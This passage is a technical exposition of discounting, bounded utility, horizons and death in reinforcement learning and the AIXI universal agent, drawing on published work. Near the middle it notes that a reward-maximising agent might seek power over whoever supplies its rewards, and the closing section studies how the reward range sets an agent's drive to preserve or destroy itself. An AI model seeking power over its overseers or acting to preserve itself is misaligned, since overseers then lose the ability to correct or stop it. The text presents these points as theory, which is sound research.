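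| Runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | Swings between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Runs of length 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | Swings between 0 and 1 | Swings between 1/3 and 2/3 | 1/2 |

With a constant γ, the runs in the second row eventually become longer than the horizon, so the horizon contains only ones or only zeros.

The theorem compares two measures of the same history, but it does not imply that agents maximising them will act alike. A discounting agent chooses actions by their discounted value from the present step, so it may accept a lower average reward forever for the sake of an early reward.

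### The argument against discounting endless tasks

Some researchers think average reward should replace discounting in tasks that never end, such as routing internet traffic or managing a warehouse. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) starts from the usual definition of an optimal policy as one that has the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists when an agent can store a separate action for each state. Large problems require function approximation, in which a single network with limited capacity handles all the states and cannot represent every policy. Among the policies it can represent, the one with the highest value in some states usually does not have the highest value in others.

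For example, suppose a robot alternates between two rooms that its network cannot tell apart, so it must act the same way in both. Action a earns 1 in the first room and 0 in the second. Action b earns 0 in the first and 1.02 in the second.

| | Discounted value from room 1 (γ = 0.9) | Discounted value from room 2 (γ = 0.9) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.50 |
| Always b | 4.83 | 5.37 | 0.51 |

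Neither policy is better in both rooms, so the definition does not choose between them, while average reward picks b.

Policies can be ranked by a weighted average of their discounted values over states. If each state's weight is how often the policy visits it, the discount doesn't affect the ranking. When the current state is drawn with these frequencies, every later state has the same distribution, so the expected reward at each step is the policy's average reward, r. The weighted value is then r + γr + γ²r + …, or r/(1 − γ), which ranks policies by their average reward whatever γ is. In the three-state loop, the discounted values at γ = 0.9 are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96, and their mean is 10, which equals r/(1 − γ) with r = 1.

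The other obvious choice is to count only the states where the agent starts. This gives every policy a single number, the expected utility of a discounting agent at the beginning of its life. Naik and colleagues reject it because it gives too much importance to the early part of an endless life, whose states the agent may never see again. This is a reasonable objection to time preference, but it does not show that discounting has no objective to maximise, so the paper's title claims more than the argument establishes.

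The argument is also weaker when an outside event may end the task at any step, because the early part of the agent's life then matters more. Average reward works best when the agent can recover from its mistakes. Hutter objects that this is not always possible in the real world, where losing an arm, for example, is irreversible.

Naik and colleagues accept that discounting may be useful inside an algorithm whose goal is average reward. But they warn that common methods such as Q-learning, which pick the action with the highest estimated discounted value, do not maximise the average, because their choices can depend on γ.

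### Learning with centred rewards

Average-reward methods have weaker guarantees than discounted ones. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) explains that the update for estimating a policy's value does not shrink errors, however they are measured. If two sets of estimates differ by the same constant in every state, they still differ by that constant after an update without discounting. Existing proofs of convergence therefore need extra assumptions or prove less. Still, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, cite several average-reward versions of deep learning algorithms that improved on their discounted counterparts in simulated robot tasks.

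Reward centring is a compromise that keeps the discount but subtracts an estimate of the average reward, r, from every reward. This removes the constant r/(1 − γ) from the values. Without centring, a network has to learn that constant for every state, and small errors in it can hide the differences between actions. In an endless task, centring doesn't change the agent's preferences, because every reward shifts by the same amount.

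Naik and colleagues tested centring on a task in which an agent accepts or rejects jobs for a group of servers. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999 increased the typical size of the learned values from 27 to 1,434 without centring, but only from 0.12 to 0.51 with it. Ordinary Q-learning performed worse as γ approached 1, but centred Q-learning did not. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to every reward also changed how ordinary Q-learning performed, but made little difference to the centred version.

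Wan and colleagues ran larger tests with simulated robots and Atari games. Without centring, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 usually reduced performance. In one version of a task where a humanoid robot must run, the increase cut four algorithms' advantage over random behaviour by 42% to 75%. Adding 100 to every reward made three of the four perform worse than random behaviour. Centring improved or maintained performance throughout. The average gains on the robot tasks ranged from 9% for PPO to 158% for an algorithm called SAC, but most of SAC's gain came from one swimming task. On the other 14 tasks, SAC's average gain was about 7%.

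Wan and colleagues found that performance still declined at high values of γ with centring, though much less sharply than without it. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports the same for some tasks with its own centred version of SAC.

Centring can also ruin a task that ends. In the earlier maze example, each step earns −1, so centring would turn every reward into 0 and leave the agent no reason to escape.

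Treating a task as endless can change behaviour even when the learning algorithm stays the same. Wan and colleagues trained SAC on the humanoid task in two ways. In one, the return stopped when the robot was about to fall. In the other, the robot paid a penalty of 10 points, returned to its starting position and carried on. Over 10,000 steps, the first robot needed 1.4 resets on average and earned 6.2 points per step, while the second needed 164 resets but earned about 8.0 points per step.

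## Why the universal agent AIXI needs bounded utility

Unlike the agents in those experiments, which each had one environment to learn about, AIXI considers every environment a computer program could produce. A very short program can produce a very large payoff. If AIXI's utility is unbounded, such payoffs can make the expected utility of every option infinite or undefined.

### How AIXI chooses an action

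Hutter treats the environment as a program. At each step, the program reads the agent's actions so far and outputs a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI does not know which program it is dealing with, so it chooses an action as follows:

1. It keeps every program that, given the actions taken so far, outputs exactly the percepts received so far.
2. It gives each of these programs a weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight. In a suitable code for programs, the weights add up to at most 1.
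3. For each policy, it works out the total future reward under each program, multiplies it by the program's weight, and adds up the results.
4. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest sum, observes the next percept, and starts again.

AIXI chooses the policy p that maximises the sum of 2^−L(q) × V(p, q) over all programs q that fit the history, where V(p, q) is the total future reward of p under q. Dividing by the total weight would turn the weights into probabilities without changing the ranking of policies.

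For example, suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 13, so the shorter has eight times the weight. The shorter program gives 1 point for pressing a green button, the longer gives 10 points for pressing a red one, and neither rewards the other button. Looking one step ahead, green scores 8 × 1 and red scores 1 × 10, so AIXI presses red. If no reward follows, the longer program no longer fits the history, and AIXI switches to green.

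*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, in which AIXI is the optimal policy for a single "mixture environment", a weighted average of all the others. The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Solomonoff's method makes the fewest prediction errors on average over all computable environments. AIXI is only an ideal, because no computer could run it exactly.

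### Payoffs that outgrow their weights

In the St Petersburg gamble, the payoff doubles each time its probability halves. With programs, the payoff can grow much faster. Suppose a program specifies a payoff of 9^9, about 387 million. Adding two characters makes it 9^9^9, meaning 9^(9^9), which has about 370 million digits. At 8 bits per character, the change divides the program's weight by only 65,536.

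Peter de Blanc turned this observation into two theorems. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that submits a number k to an unknown function and gets a number back. Its utility depends on the number it gets. The agent has already tried finitely many inputs, and it gives some probability to every computable function that fits the results. De Blanc proves that if the utility function is computable, the expected utility of an untested input converges only if utility is bounded. The proof has five steps:

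1. List all programs in a fixed order. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs when given k, ignoring programs that never finish.
2. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If it exceeded some computable function only finitely often, adding a constant to that function would give a computable function F that is always larger than B. One could then write a program that finds its own position n in the list and outputs F(n). But B(n) is at least as large as this output, which contradicts the assumption that F(n) is larger.
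3. For each n, take the program that outputs B(n) and turn it into a hypothesis about the environment. The new program repeats all the known results. Given k, it searches for a number with a utility of at least B(n), positive or negative, and outputs it. The search succeeds because utility is unbounded.
4. This conversion is a fixed procedure, so some computable function q limits how improbable the new hypothesis can be. Its probability is at least 1/q(n).
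5. By step 2, B(n) exceeds q(n) infinitely often. Each time, the hypothesis contributes at least 1 to the sum, or at most −1. A sum with infinitely many terms of this size cannot converge.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to agents that act repeatedly, as AIXI does. If utility has no upper limit, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If it has no lower limit either, every policy's expected utility is undefined. The theorem has three main assumptions:

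- The agent gives every computable environment some probability, and a computable function of the program sets a minimum for it. Weights of 2^−L meet this condition.
- Utility depends only on the agent's percepts. De Blanc considers this perhaps the most questionable assumption, and compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families instead of their families.
- Utility is "computably unbounded". This means that for any number m, an algorithm can find a finite beginning of a history that guarantees a utility above m, whatever happens afterwards.

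The undiscounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 meets the third condition, because the total can only grow. One short program gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and it alone makes every policy's expected return infinite. Excluding programs with infinite totals would not help, since others give a reward of 1 for 9^(9^9) steps and then stop. Limiting each reward therefore does not protect AIXI.

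Experience does not help either, because however long the history is, infinitely many programs reproduce it exactly and then produce an enormous payoff. Since the history fits these programs, it can never lower their probability.

Comparing two actions program by program does not remove the divergence in de Blanc's proof. The payoffs in the proof arrive whatever the agent does, so they cancel, but other short programs produce the payoff only after the first action or only after the second. The differences between the two actions then include infinitely many large terms of each sign, so their sum does not converge.

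### Four ways out

De Blanc names four ways to avoid the result. One is to consider fewer environments. If AIXI considered only programs of up to 1,000 bits, and each gave a finite payoff, every expected utility would be finite. But a program of that length can easily specify a payoff of 9^(9^(9^9)), which would outweigh everything else in the sum. The agent could rank its options, but the hypotheses with the most extreme payoffs would determine the ranking. The agent also couldn't learn that it was in an excluded environment.

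An uncomputable utility function can also keep expected utility finite. De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's percepts, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. It has no upper limit, but a program cannot output a sequence much more complex than itself, so utility grows slowly with program length. De Blanc says that this makes expected utility finite, which is true for the example weights in his paper, where the nth program has weight 2^−n.

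This is not true for AIXI's weights, which shrink more slowly down the list. A program that outputs the number n needs only about log n + 2 log log n bits (base-2 logarithms). Its weight times its utility is at least about 1/(n log n), and these terms sum to infinity over all n. The goal is also odd, since random noise would satisfy it best.

The theorem does not apply to utility functions that depend on the world itself instead of the agent's percepts. Whether expected utility is finite then depends on the function. De Blanc suspects that the argument extends to some of these functions. It probably extends to an agent that maximizes the number of happy people, because a short program can describe a world with 9^(9^9) of them.

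The last option, which de Blanc calls perhaps the simplest, is to use a bounded utility function. Expected utility is then finite for every choice of weights and every set of environments.

### The bounds in use

The theory of universal agents usually relies on limits on each reward and on the total weight of all time steps. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the discount weights have a finite sum. If that sum is Γ, every return lies between 0 and Γ. A fixed lifetime of m steps is the special case in which the first m weights are 1 and the rest are 0.

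Leike and Hutter also assume finitely many actions and percepts. Together with the limits on reward and discounting, this guarantees that every environment has an optimal policy. They prove that no algorithm can converge on AIXI's exact choices, partly because an algorithm cannot always detect a tie between two actions. But for any margin ε, some algorithm converges on a policy whose value is within ε of the best.

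Requiring a finite set of rewards is less restrictive than it sounds. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a real agent can only observe rewards to limited precision. Rounding rewards between 0 and 1 to the nearest hundredth leaves 101 possible values. At γ = 0.99, this changes the return by at most 0.5, out of a maximum of 100. If rewards had no bound, rounding would still leave infinitely many values.

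Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, use a different limit. They measure an agent's intelligence by its expected total reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. They do not want the measure to depend on a discount factor. A horizon of 5 steps is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. So they drop discounting and admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. An environment may give rewards of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, or nothing for a million steps and then a single reward of 1.

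This removes the agent's preference for early rewards, since any time preference is now part of the environment. But a best policy may still not exist. The button that gives a reward of 1 − 1/t when pressed at step t satisfies the condition, and pressing it later always gives more.

Legg and Hutter's condition also limits the environments, not the agent's goal. An agent that adds up its rewards still has an unbounded utility function, but it never considers an environment in which the total could exceed 1. This is closer to de Blanc's smaller set of hypotheses than to bounded utility. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* describes the condition as natural for an artificial game such as chess. More generally, it suggests a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent. If that system imposed the limit, the limit would be a true bound on utility.

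In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to turn the measure into a practical test. They generated random programs in a very simple language to use as environments, but had no way of knowing whether a given program would respect the limit on total reward. Discounting would have bounded the returns, but it would also have given the least weight to late steps, when an agent has learned the most. They instead used undiscounted rewards between −100 and 100 in trials of fixed length.

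### Rewards of 0 and 1

*On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) shows that an agent like AIXI can learn from rewards that are only ever 0 or 1, so how finely rewards vary within a bounded range matters little for learning. One of Catt's methods replaces each reward with a biased coin toss. A reward of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, which leaves the expected reward at that step unchanged. The method needs bounded rewards because a probability cannot exceed 1.

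Catt proves that the agent's mixture of binary environments keeps the property that makes its predictions converge to the truth. For a large class of environments, a slightly different conversion also preserves the exact value of every policy that ignores past rewards. This class includes every environment in which past rewards do not affect what happens next, such as standard Markov decision processes.

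If past rewards affect the future, a binary record of rewards may be unable to preserve exact values. In Catt's counterexample, the first reward is 0, 1/2 or 1, and the average reward per step afterwards is 1, 2/3 or 1/3 respectively. At γ = 0.99, these futures are worth 100, 66.7 and 33.3. A binary record of the first reward has only two possible values, so at least two of the three histories look the same and must have the same value. The agent could tell them apart if the observations also recorded the original reward.

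AIXI still needs discounting or a fixed lifetime, because binary rewards alone do not bound the return.

### Any continuous utility over histories

Wyeth and Hutter's version of AIXI, published in December 2025, keeps the weights on programs but replaces the return with a utility function over whole histories, including those that end early, so it does not need rewards. They want users to be able to specify the goal directly, partly for safety, because an agent that maximises rewards from outside might seek power over whoever provides them.

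The only major restriction on the utility function is that it must be continuous over histories, which rules out the button example. This means that for every infinite history and every margin ε, there is a step after which changing the rest of the history alters its utility by at most ε. Many goals besides a discounted sum of rewards satisfy this condition. For example, an agent could count the red and blue lights it sees, discount both counts, and take the smaller one as its utility. The value of another red light would then depend on how many blue ones it had seen.

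Wyeth and Hutter do not require a bound separately, because a continuous utility function is already bounded when there are finitely many actions and percepts. For example, if each step can turn out in only four ways, a utility function with no upper limit cannot be continuous.

1. Sort all histories into four groups by their first step. If utility had an upper limit in each group, the largest of the four limits would apply to all histories. So utility must be unbounded in at least one group.
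2. Choose such a group and sort it by the second step. Again, utility must be unbounded in at least one of the four smaller groups.
3. Repeating this forever picks out a single endless history. However long a beginning of it one takes, utility is unbounded among the histories that share that beginning.
4. The chosen history has some finite utility, say 7. By continuity, all histories that share a long enough beginning with it have a utility between 6 and 8, which contradicts step 3.

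The same argument gives a lower limit. Histories that end early add one more group at each step, but that group contains a single history with a finite utility, so it does not affect the conclusion.

To see how continuity fails for an unbounded goal, suppose an agent reads one character at a time, and its utility is the value of the first complete expression it reads. One possible history is 9^9^9^9…, which never ends. Whatever finite utility the agent assigns to this history, there is another with the same first million characters in which the expression then ends, and its utility is gigantic.

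The argument works only if the number of possible percepts is finite. If a percept could be any whole number, an agent's utility could be the first number it saw. This function is continuous, because it depends only on the first percept, but it is unbounded. De Blanc allows such percepts. With finitely many possible percepts, any utility function that meets his definition of computable is continuous and therefore bounded. His theorem still applies to goals such as undiscounted total reward, for which an algorithm can calculate ever-higher lower bounds but no upper bound.

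Hutter writes that the whole numbers would be the ideal set of percepts, but that using them would first require showing that a best action exists. He suggests finite sets instead, such as all strings of 65,536 bits.

Continuity also forces an agent to neglect the distant future. For any margin ε, the beginning of a history is unsettled if its possible continuations differ in utility by more than ε. If there were unsettled beginnings of every length, the same sorting argument would produce an endless history whose beginnings are all unsettled, which continuity rules out. So for each ε there is a number of steps, the same for every history, after which nothing can change the utility by more than ε. Wyeth and Hutter's agent therefore has an effective horizon, like a discounting agent, even though its utility can depend on much more than rewards.

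## Horizons and discount functions for AIXI

A continuous utility function makes an agent neglect everything beyond some point in the future, but neither continuity nor AIXI's formula determines where that point is. Hutter calls the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model, first in a 2000 report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and again in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Experience can rule out programs that AIXI considers, but it cannot correct the horizon, because the horizon is part of the goal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still lists a time horizon or discounting scheme among AIXI's core assumptions.

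Hutter's "only" now looks too strong. The weights on programs depend on the programming language, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that an unlucky choice of weights can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

### How each option weights the future

Let w(t) be the weight of the reward at step t, and let Γ(k) = w(k) + w(k+1) + … be the total weight that remains at age k. For a fraction ε, Leike defines the effective horizon at age k as the smallest number of steps h for which Γ(k+h)/Γ(k) is at most ε. Depending on the weights, this horizon can change with age. The table uses ε = 1% and rewards between 0 and 1.

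| Option | Weight of step t | Highest possible return | Horizon at age 1,000 | Horizon at age 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime, m = 2 million | 1 up to step m, then 0 | 2 million | 1.98 million | 990,000 |
| Moving window, H = 1,000 | 1 for the next 1,000 steps, then 0 | 1,000 at each age | 990 | 990 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.99^(t−1) | 100 | 459 | 459 |
| Power | 1/(t(t+1)) | 1 | 99,000 | 99 million |
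| Near-harmonic | 1/(t ln² t), from t = 2 | 2.1 | About 10^300 | About 10^600 |
| Universal | 2^−K(t) | At most 1 | Not computable | Not computable |

A fixed lifetime of m steps is the right choice if the designer knows when the agent will stop. Hutter points out that designers usually don't know, because how long people run an agent depends on how well it works. Rewards after step m don't count, so at step m the agent would give up any amount of later reward for a slightly higher immediate one.

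An agent with a moving window considers only the next H steps, so it needs no final date. Chess programs use such a window when they search a fixed number of moves ahead. Because the window shifts forward at every step, the agent maximises a new bounded function each time, and no single utility function over histories describes all its choices.

Geometric discounting has the same short horizon at every age, so even after a million steps the agent neglects everything beyond it. Hutter objects that the time scale 1/(1 − γ) is as arbitrary as the lifetime m.

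Power discounting gives step t the weight t^−β for some β above 1, and the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. The weights 1/(t(t+1)) behave like the case β = 2. Hutter sees some appeal in a horizon that grows with age, since it avoids a fixed time scale and people aged k years rarely plan more than about k years ahead.

An agent with these weights is still timid, but less so as it ages. Suppose it gets 1 point for every step it is alive. At age k, it values n further steps at n/(n + k) of the maximum. At age 100 this is n/(n + 100), the same curve as in the first version of the devil's deals, so the agent takes five trades and stops at 100,000 steps. At age one million, it takes nine trades and stops at a billion steps.

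Power discounting makes the agent's early decisions shortsighted. The first step alone has half of the total weight, and all the steps after the thousandth together have about 0.001. At the first step, the agent would therefore give up every reward after step 1,000 to raise its first reward by 0.002. If that loss is permanent, the agent can't undo it later, when its horizon is longer.

The universal discount gives step t the weight 2^−K(t), where K(t) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the number t. These weights sum to at most 1. A large number can have a short program, so a distant step can have a large weight. For example, step 9^(9^9) outweighs a typical step whose number has a hundred digits. For any computable function f, adding a fixed number of bits to a program for t gives a program for f(t), so step f(t) has at least a fixed fraction of step t's weight. This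 is roughly why the horizon outgrows every computable function.

Hutter describes this discount function as giving the largest horizon that guarantees a finite sum of rewards which an algorithm can approximate from below. In the long run it neglects the future less than the other options do, but unevenly. The agent prefers a reward at step 1,000,000 to one at most nearby steps, only because the number 1,000,000 has a short description.

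Hutter was unsure how much the choice matters. He thought it might matter little as long as the horizon is large and simple to describe, such as a lifetime of 2^(2^16) steps, a number with almost 20,000 digits.

### Imitating a faster discount

Hutter favours the universal discount because a designer can make such an agent more impatient by shrinking its rewards over time. For a simpler case, suppose an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps weights them all equally, but its designer gives it a reward of 0.99^t instead of 1 for a success at step t. The agent's total reward is then a discounted sum with γ = 0.99, so it behaves like a discounting agent until step m.

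A designer can make an agent with discount weights w(t) imitate one with weights v(t) by multiplying each reward by v(t)/w(t) and then scaling all rewards to fit under the cap. This works only if the ratio is bounded. When w is the universal discount, the ratio is bounded for every computable discount v whose weights have a finite sum, so the designer could imitate any of them.

A designer who controls the rewards can correct a horizon that is too long, but correcting one that is too short is much harder. An agent with γ = 0.99 gives a reward at step 1,000 about 23,000 times less weight than one at step 1. The designer could compensate by cutting the first reward to 1/23,000 of its size, but cannot do this for an endless future because the first reward would have to shrink to zero.

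### Agents that change their plans

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, study agents whose weights may change with age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time consistent if, in every environment, the plan that was best at one age is still best at every later age. They prove that this holds exactly when, for every age k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

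d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for all t ≥ k

The condition is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change which plan is best. It is also necessary. Suppose the agent's relative weights for two future dates change as it gets older. Then there are rewards for the two dates such that the agent prefers the first at one age and the second at another. In an environment that offers only a choice between these two rewards, the agent changes its plan.

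A fixed lifetime, power discounting and the universal discount all satisfy the condition because they give each time step a fixed weight. If weights depend only on the delay from the present, geometric discounting is the only consistent choice, a result that Lattimore and Hutter trace to Robert Strotz in 1955. A moving window therefore fails the condition. A window that lengthens with age also fails it, and *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* warns that planning up to step k² at age k can produce very poor policies.

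Hyperbolic discounting fails too. It weights a reward n steps away by 1/(1 + κn), where a larger κ means more impatience. Economists often use it to explain reversals like the earlier one between $100 and $110. Suppose κ is 0.2 per day, and someone can have $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31.

| Day of the choice | Value of $100 on day 30 | Value of $110 on day 31 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3 | 15.3 | $110 |
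| 25 | 50.0 | 50.0 | Neither |
| 30 | 100.0 | 91.7 | $100 |

The person plans to wait for the $110 but changes their mind in the last five days. Power discounting has a similar curve, but it measures time from the agent's birth instead of from the present, so the relative weight of day 30 and day 31 never changes.

An agent that foresees its own changes of mind can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter apply this to the agent with a two-step window that never presses its button. In their version, pressing at step t gives a reward of t/(t+1). The agent's successive selves can reach two stable agreements, which are to press at the first odd step, for 1/2, or at the first even step, for 2/3. Either is better than never pressing, but the theory does not determine which one the selves will follow. Lattimore and Hutter take this as a further reason to use consistent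 weights.

Slight inconsistency in the discount weights over time does little harm. The loss, measured by the agent's original weights, is provably bounded by the total amount the weights change. Rounding errors in a geometric discount are therefore harmless.

### Discounting experiments in AIXIjs

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested several discount functions in AIXIjs, a browser-based demonstration of the theory of universal agents. Their agent had an exact model of its environment, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in learning.

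At each step the agent had two actions. One gave 4 points at once and returned the agent to the start. The other gave nothing until the agent had taken it six times in a row, and then gave 1,000. Over 200 steps, an agent that always took the small reward earned 792 points, and one that always went for the large reward earned 33,000. The agent chose its actions by sampling possible futures, looking 10 steps ahead with geometric and hyperbolic discounting and 7 steps ahead with power discounting.

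- With geometric discounting, it took only small rewards when γ was 0.4 or less and only large ones when γ was 0.6 or more. At 0.5 it switched erratically between the two. It never departed from its plans.
- With power discounting and β = 1.01, it took small rewards for about 100 steps, then began to collect large ones, and pursued only large ones by the end. It earned 15,412 points.
- With hyperbolic discounting and κ = 1.8, it planned at every step to take one more small reward and then set out for the large one. It made the same plan 200 times and never set out.

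Lamont and colleagues conclude that these results match the theory, but values calculated from their formulas suggest otherwise. With β = 1.01, the 1,000 points at step six are worth about 164 at the start, while six small rewards are worth about 10. An exact planner would go for the large reward immediately, so a growing horizon cannot explain the first 100 steps. The sampling method is a more likely cause, since the values it compares shrink as the agent ages and its settings had to be specially adjusted for this discount. Sampling may also have affected the geometric agent, which should have switched at a γ of about 0.36.

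The hyperbolic results are harder to explain. The agent was short-sighted at low values of κ and far-sighted at high ones, the opposite of what the formula implies. Under the formula, it should also have preferred the large reward at every κ tested, from 1 to 3. At κ = 1.8, the large reward alone is worth 100 if the agent sets out immediately, while six small rewards are worth about 8.

Hyperbolic discounting can still produce this kind of procrastination if the large reward is reduced. Suppose that reward is 100 points, κ is 1, and the agent plans seven steps ahead. Setting out now is worth 17.2, taking one small reward first is worth 18.3, and taking only small rewards is worth 10.4. The agent therefore waits one step. At the next step it faces the same choice with the same values, so it never leaves.

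### Long horizons and learning

AIXI has to learn about its environment, and its horizon affects how much exploration seems worthwhile. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown average payouts. Hutter notes in his 2006 article on discounting that for every fixed γ below 1, even the best policy given the agent's beliefs can settle on an inferior machine forever. More tests would reduce reward now, and most of their benefit lies beyond the horizon. With weights of about 1/t², the horizon keeps growing, and the agent eventually does as well as if it had known the payouts. The same holds in environments with finitely many states where no mistake is permanent.

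Across all computable environments, however, a growing horizon makes learning harder. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) ask whether an agent's value can approach that of the best policy for its environment. The strong version requires the gap between the two to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the average gap over the agent's life, so the agent can keep exploring occasionally forever.

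They show that the weak version is possible with geometric discounting. Their agent usually follows the best policy for the first listed environment that fits its history. At step k, it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/k, and the burst lasts about log k steps. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, so the agent finds whatever matters within it, but they take up only about a hundred of the first million steps.

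With weights of 1/(t(t+1)), no agent can achieve even the weak version. The proof uses an environment where one button pays 1/2 and another pays 1/4. In a second environment, the lower-paying button starts to pay 1 once the agent has pressed it continuously from some step t to step 2t. The agent's horizon is long enough to make this worthwhile, but each test takes as many steps as the agent has already taken. An agent that keeps testing loses too much in the first environment, while one that stops misses the bonus in a version of the second where only later tests trigger it.

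AIXI does not achieve the weak version even with geometric discounting. Hutter had conjectured that it would, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. In *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau argued that AIXI's behaviour is still the most rational. The two conclusions are compatible because stopping maximises an agent's expected return when its beliefs imply that exploration would lose more reward than it gains, even if those beliefs are wrong.

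Extra exploration can help, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent samples an environment from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that achieves strong asymptotic optimality with a bounded horizon. Lattimore and Hutter had proved this impossible for computable discounts, but their proof covers only agents that do not randomise, and Inq randomises. The 2019 paper tentatively suggests that no agent could achieve strong asymptotic optimality with an unbounded horizon.

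These guarantees imply little about an agent's total reward. An agent that destroys itself on its first step satisfies even the strong version, because every policy receives zero reward from then on, so the gap is zero.

### Computing the best action

The horizon also affects whether an algorithm can approximate AIXI. Leike and Hutter found that an algorithm can converge on nearly optimal choices. This result always holds for a fixed lifetime, but with an endless discounted future and Hutter's original formula, it fails for some weightings of programs.

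The original formula causes the difference because it counts rewards only in histories that never end, and no finite calculation can establish in general that a program will keep producing percepts forever. It can also lead to bad choices. If one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 followed by endless zeros, an agent using the formula chooses the second. Leike and Hutter correct this by counting every reward the agent receives, whether or not the history continues. An algorithm can then converge on nearly optimal choices for an endless future too. This holds even for the universal discount, because an algorithm can approximate its weights from below.

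If the environment is known and certain to continue, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal action in a finite time that it can determine in advance. It searches only as far as the effective horizon, which it can calculate under geometric or power discounting. This method fails under the universal discount because the horizon grows faster than any computable function.

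## Death, negative rewards and extreme hypotheses in AIXI

Leike and Hutter assign zero reward to everything after a history ends early. This affects every choice AIXI makes, because AIXI always assigns some probability to the program that produces its percepts stopping.

### Probabilities that sum to less than 1

AIXI has to include programs that eventually stop producing percepts, because no algorithm can identify them all in advance. Suppose that, after some history, programs with 60% of the weight predict a light, programs with 30% predict darkness, and the remaining 10% will never output anything again. AIXI's probabilities for the next percept then sum to 0.9. In such a distribution, called a semimeasure, the probability of a history can be greater than the total probability of its possible continuations.

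*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of the probability that it dies at this step. An agent chooses each action in response to its latest percept, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again.

They prove that a value-maximising agent treats death in this sense exactly like entering a state that it can never leave and where the reward is always 0. Assigning the missing probability to a "death percept" that has a reward of 0 and repeats forever makes the probabilities sum to 1. This adds only zeros to the expected return, so every policy keeps its value. The designer doesn't have to specify the value of death for AIXI, because the formula already sets it to 0.

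### Where the reward interval lies

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, nothing is worse than death. If they lie between −1 and 0, nothing is better. Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows its environment:

- If rewards are never negative and some action has a value above 0, the agent never takes an action that leads to certain death.
- If all rewards are negative and some action leads to certain death, the agent takes such an action.

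Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can earn 0.7 per step forever or take an action that kills it. Living is worth 70 and dying is worth 0, so it lives. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living is worth −30 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself. The range of possible returns is 100 wide in both cases, but the return from dying is the lowest in the range before the subtraction and the highest after it.

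Adding a constant to rewards has the same effect in a task that can end, but here the designer need not have included an ending. Leike notes that shifting rewards leaves the best policies unchanged if the environment's probabilities sum to 1. Otherwise, keeping them unchanged requires shifting the reward after the end too, which here means adding an explicit death state.

If the interval includes both positive and negative rewards, the agent prefers death whenever its best expected return is below 0. With rewards between −0.5 and 0.5, an agent that can earn 0.2 per step chooses to live, and one that can do no better than −0.1 chooses to die. Martin and colleagues describe the reward range as a way to adjust the agent's drive to preserve itself, and they tentatively suggest using it as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so,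 instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be dangerous, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a hard design problem.

### What survival teaches the agent

AIXI does not know its environment, so it has to estimate its risk of death, and its evidence is biased because it only observes histories in which it has survived. Suppose it starts with equal weight on two hypotheses that predict the same percepts, except that one includes a 1% chance of death at every step. Its initial estimate of the risk is 0.5% per step. The probability of surviving 500 steps is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, under the risky hypothesis and 1 under the safe one. An agent that is still alive after 500 steps therefore estimates the risk at about 0.007% per step, even if the true risk is 1%.

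Martin and colleagues prove that, on the path AIXI takes, its estimated risk of death tends to zero whatever the true risk is. Only the agent's death could be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the agent cannot learn from it.

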